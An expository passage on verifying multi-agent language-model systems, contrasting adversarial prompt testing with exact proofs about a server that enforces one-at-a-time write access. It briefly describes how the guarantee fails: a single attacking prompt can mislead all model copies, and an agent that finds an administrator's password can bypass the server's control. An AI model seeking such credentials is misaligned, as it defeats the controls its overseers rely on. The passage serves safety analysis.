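It gives no protection against an attacker who finds one message that misleads every copy of the model. The failure rate in a test with ordinary prompts might be one in a million, but an attacker who knows a prompt that causes the failure can send it to all the agents. Tests in which people or other models search for such prompts are more informative than random sampling, but they still do not give a failure probability, because the next attacker may search differently or for longer.

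### Exact proofs with the same agents

Exact proofs do not need the assumptions about rates and independence, but they rely on a list of possible moves, which is very long for a language model. The usual sampling rule gives every token a positive probability, so the model can in principle write any text. A strict proof that once a population has agreed on one word, it never uses the other would therefore fail, even if the other word would not appear in a billion years.

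Exact methods are more useful when ordinary software limits what the agents can do. Suppose a million agents need write access to a file, and a server grants it to one agent at a time and rejects all other writes. To prove mutual exclusion, a verifier can assume that the agents may send any message at any time, and then needs to check only the server's code. The proof holds however large the agents' contexts are, and even if the agents all fail together, learn from one another, change with every update or work for an attacker, because none of this affects the server's rules.

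For the same reason, such a proof doesn't need a cutoff theorem or the assumption that the agents run the same finite program. It does assume that there is no other way to write to the file. An agent that finds an administrator's password can break the guarantee, and a capable agent may look for one, whereas a computer in the worm model can make only the moves that the modeller listed. The verifier also has to trust the server's hardware and operating system, or include them in the proof.

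A requirement about the content of the agents' work is harder to enforce this way. The server can reject a write from the wrong agent, but it cannot check whether a medical summary is accurate unless someone can state accuracy as a rule that a program can test.

If the agents may do anything, one of them may keep its access forever. A time limit on the server prevents this, and the verifier can then prove that every agent that keeps asking eventually gets a turn, provided the server handles requests in order. Predicting how many agents finish their work within an hour requires measuring how long they take and how often they fail together.
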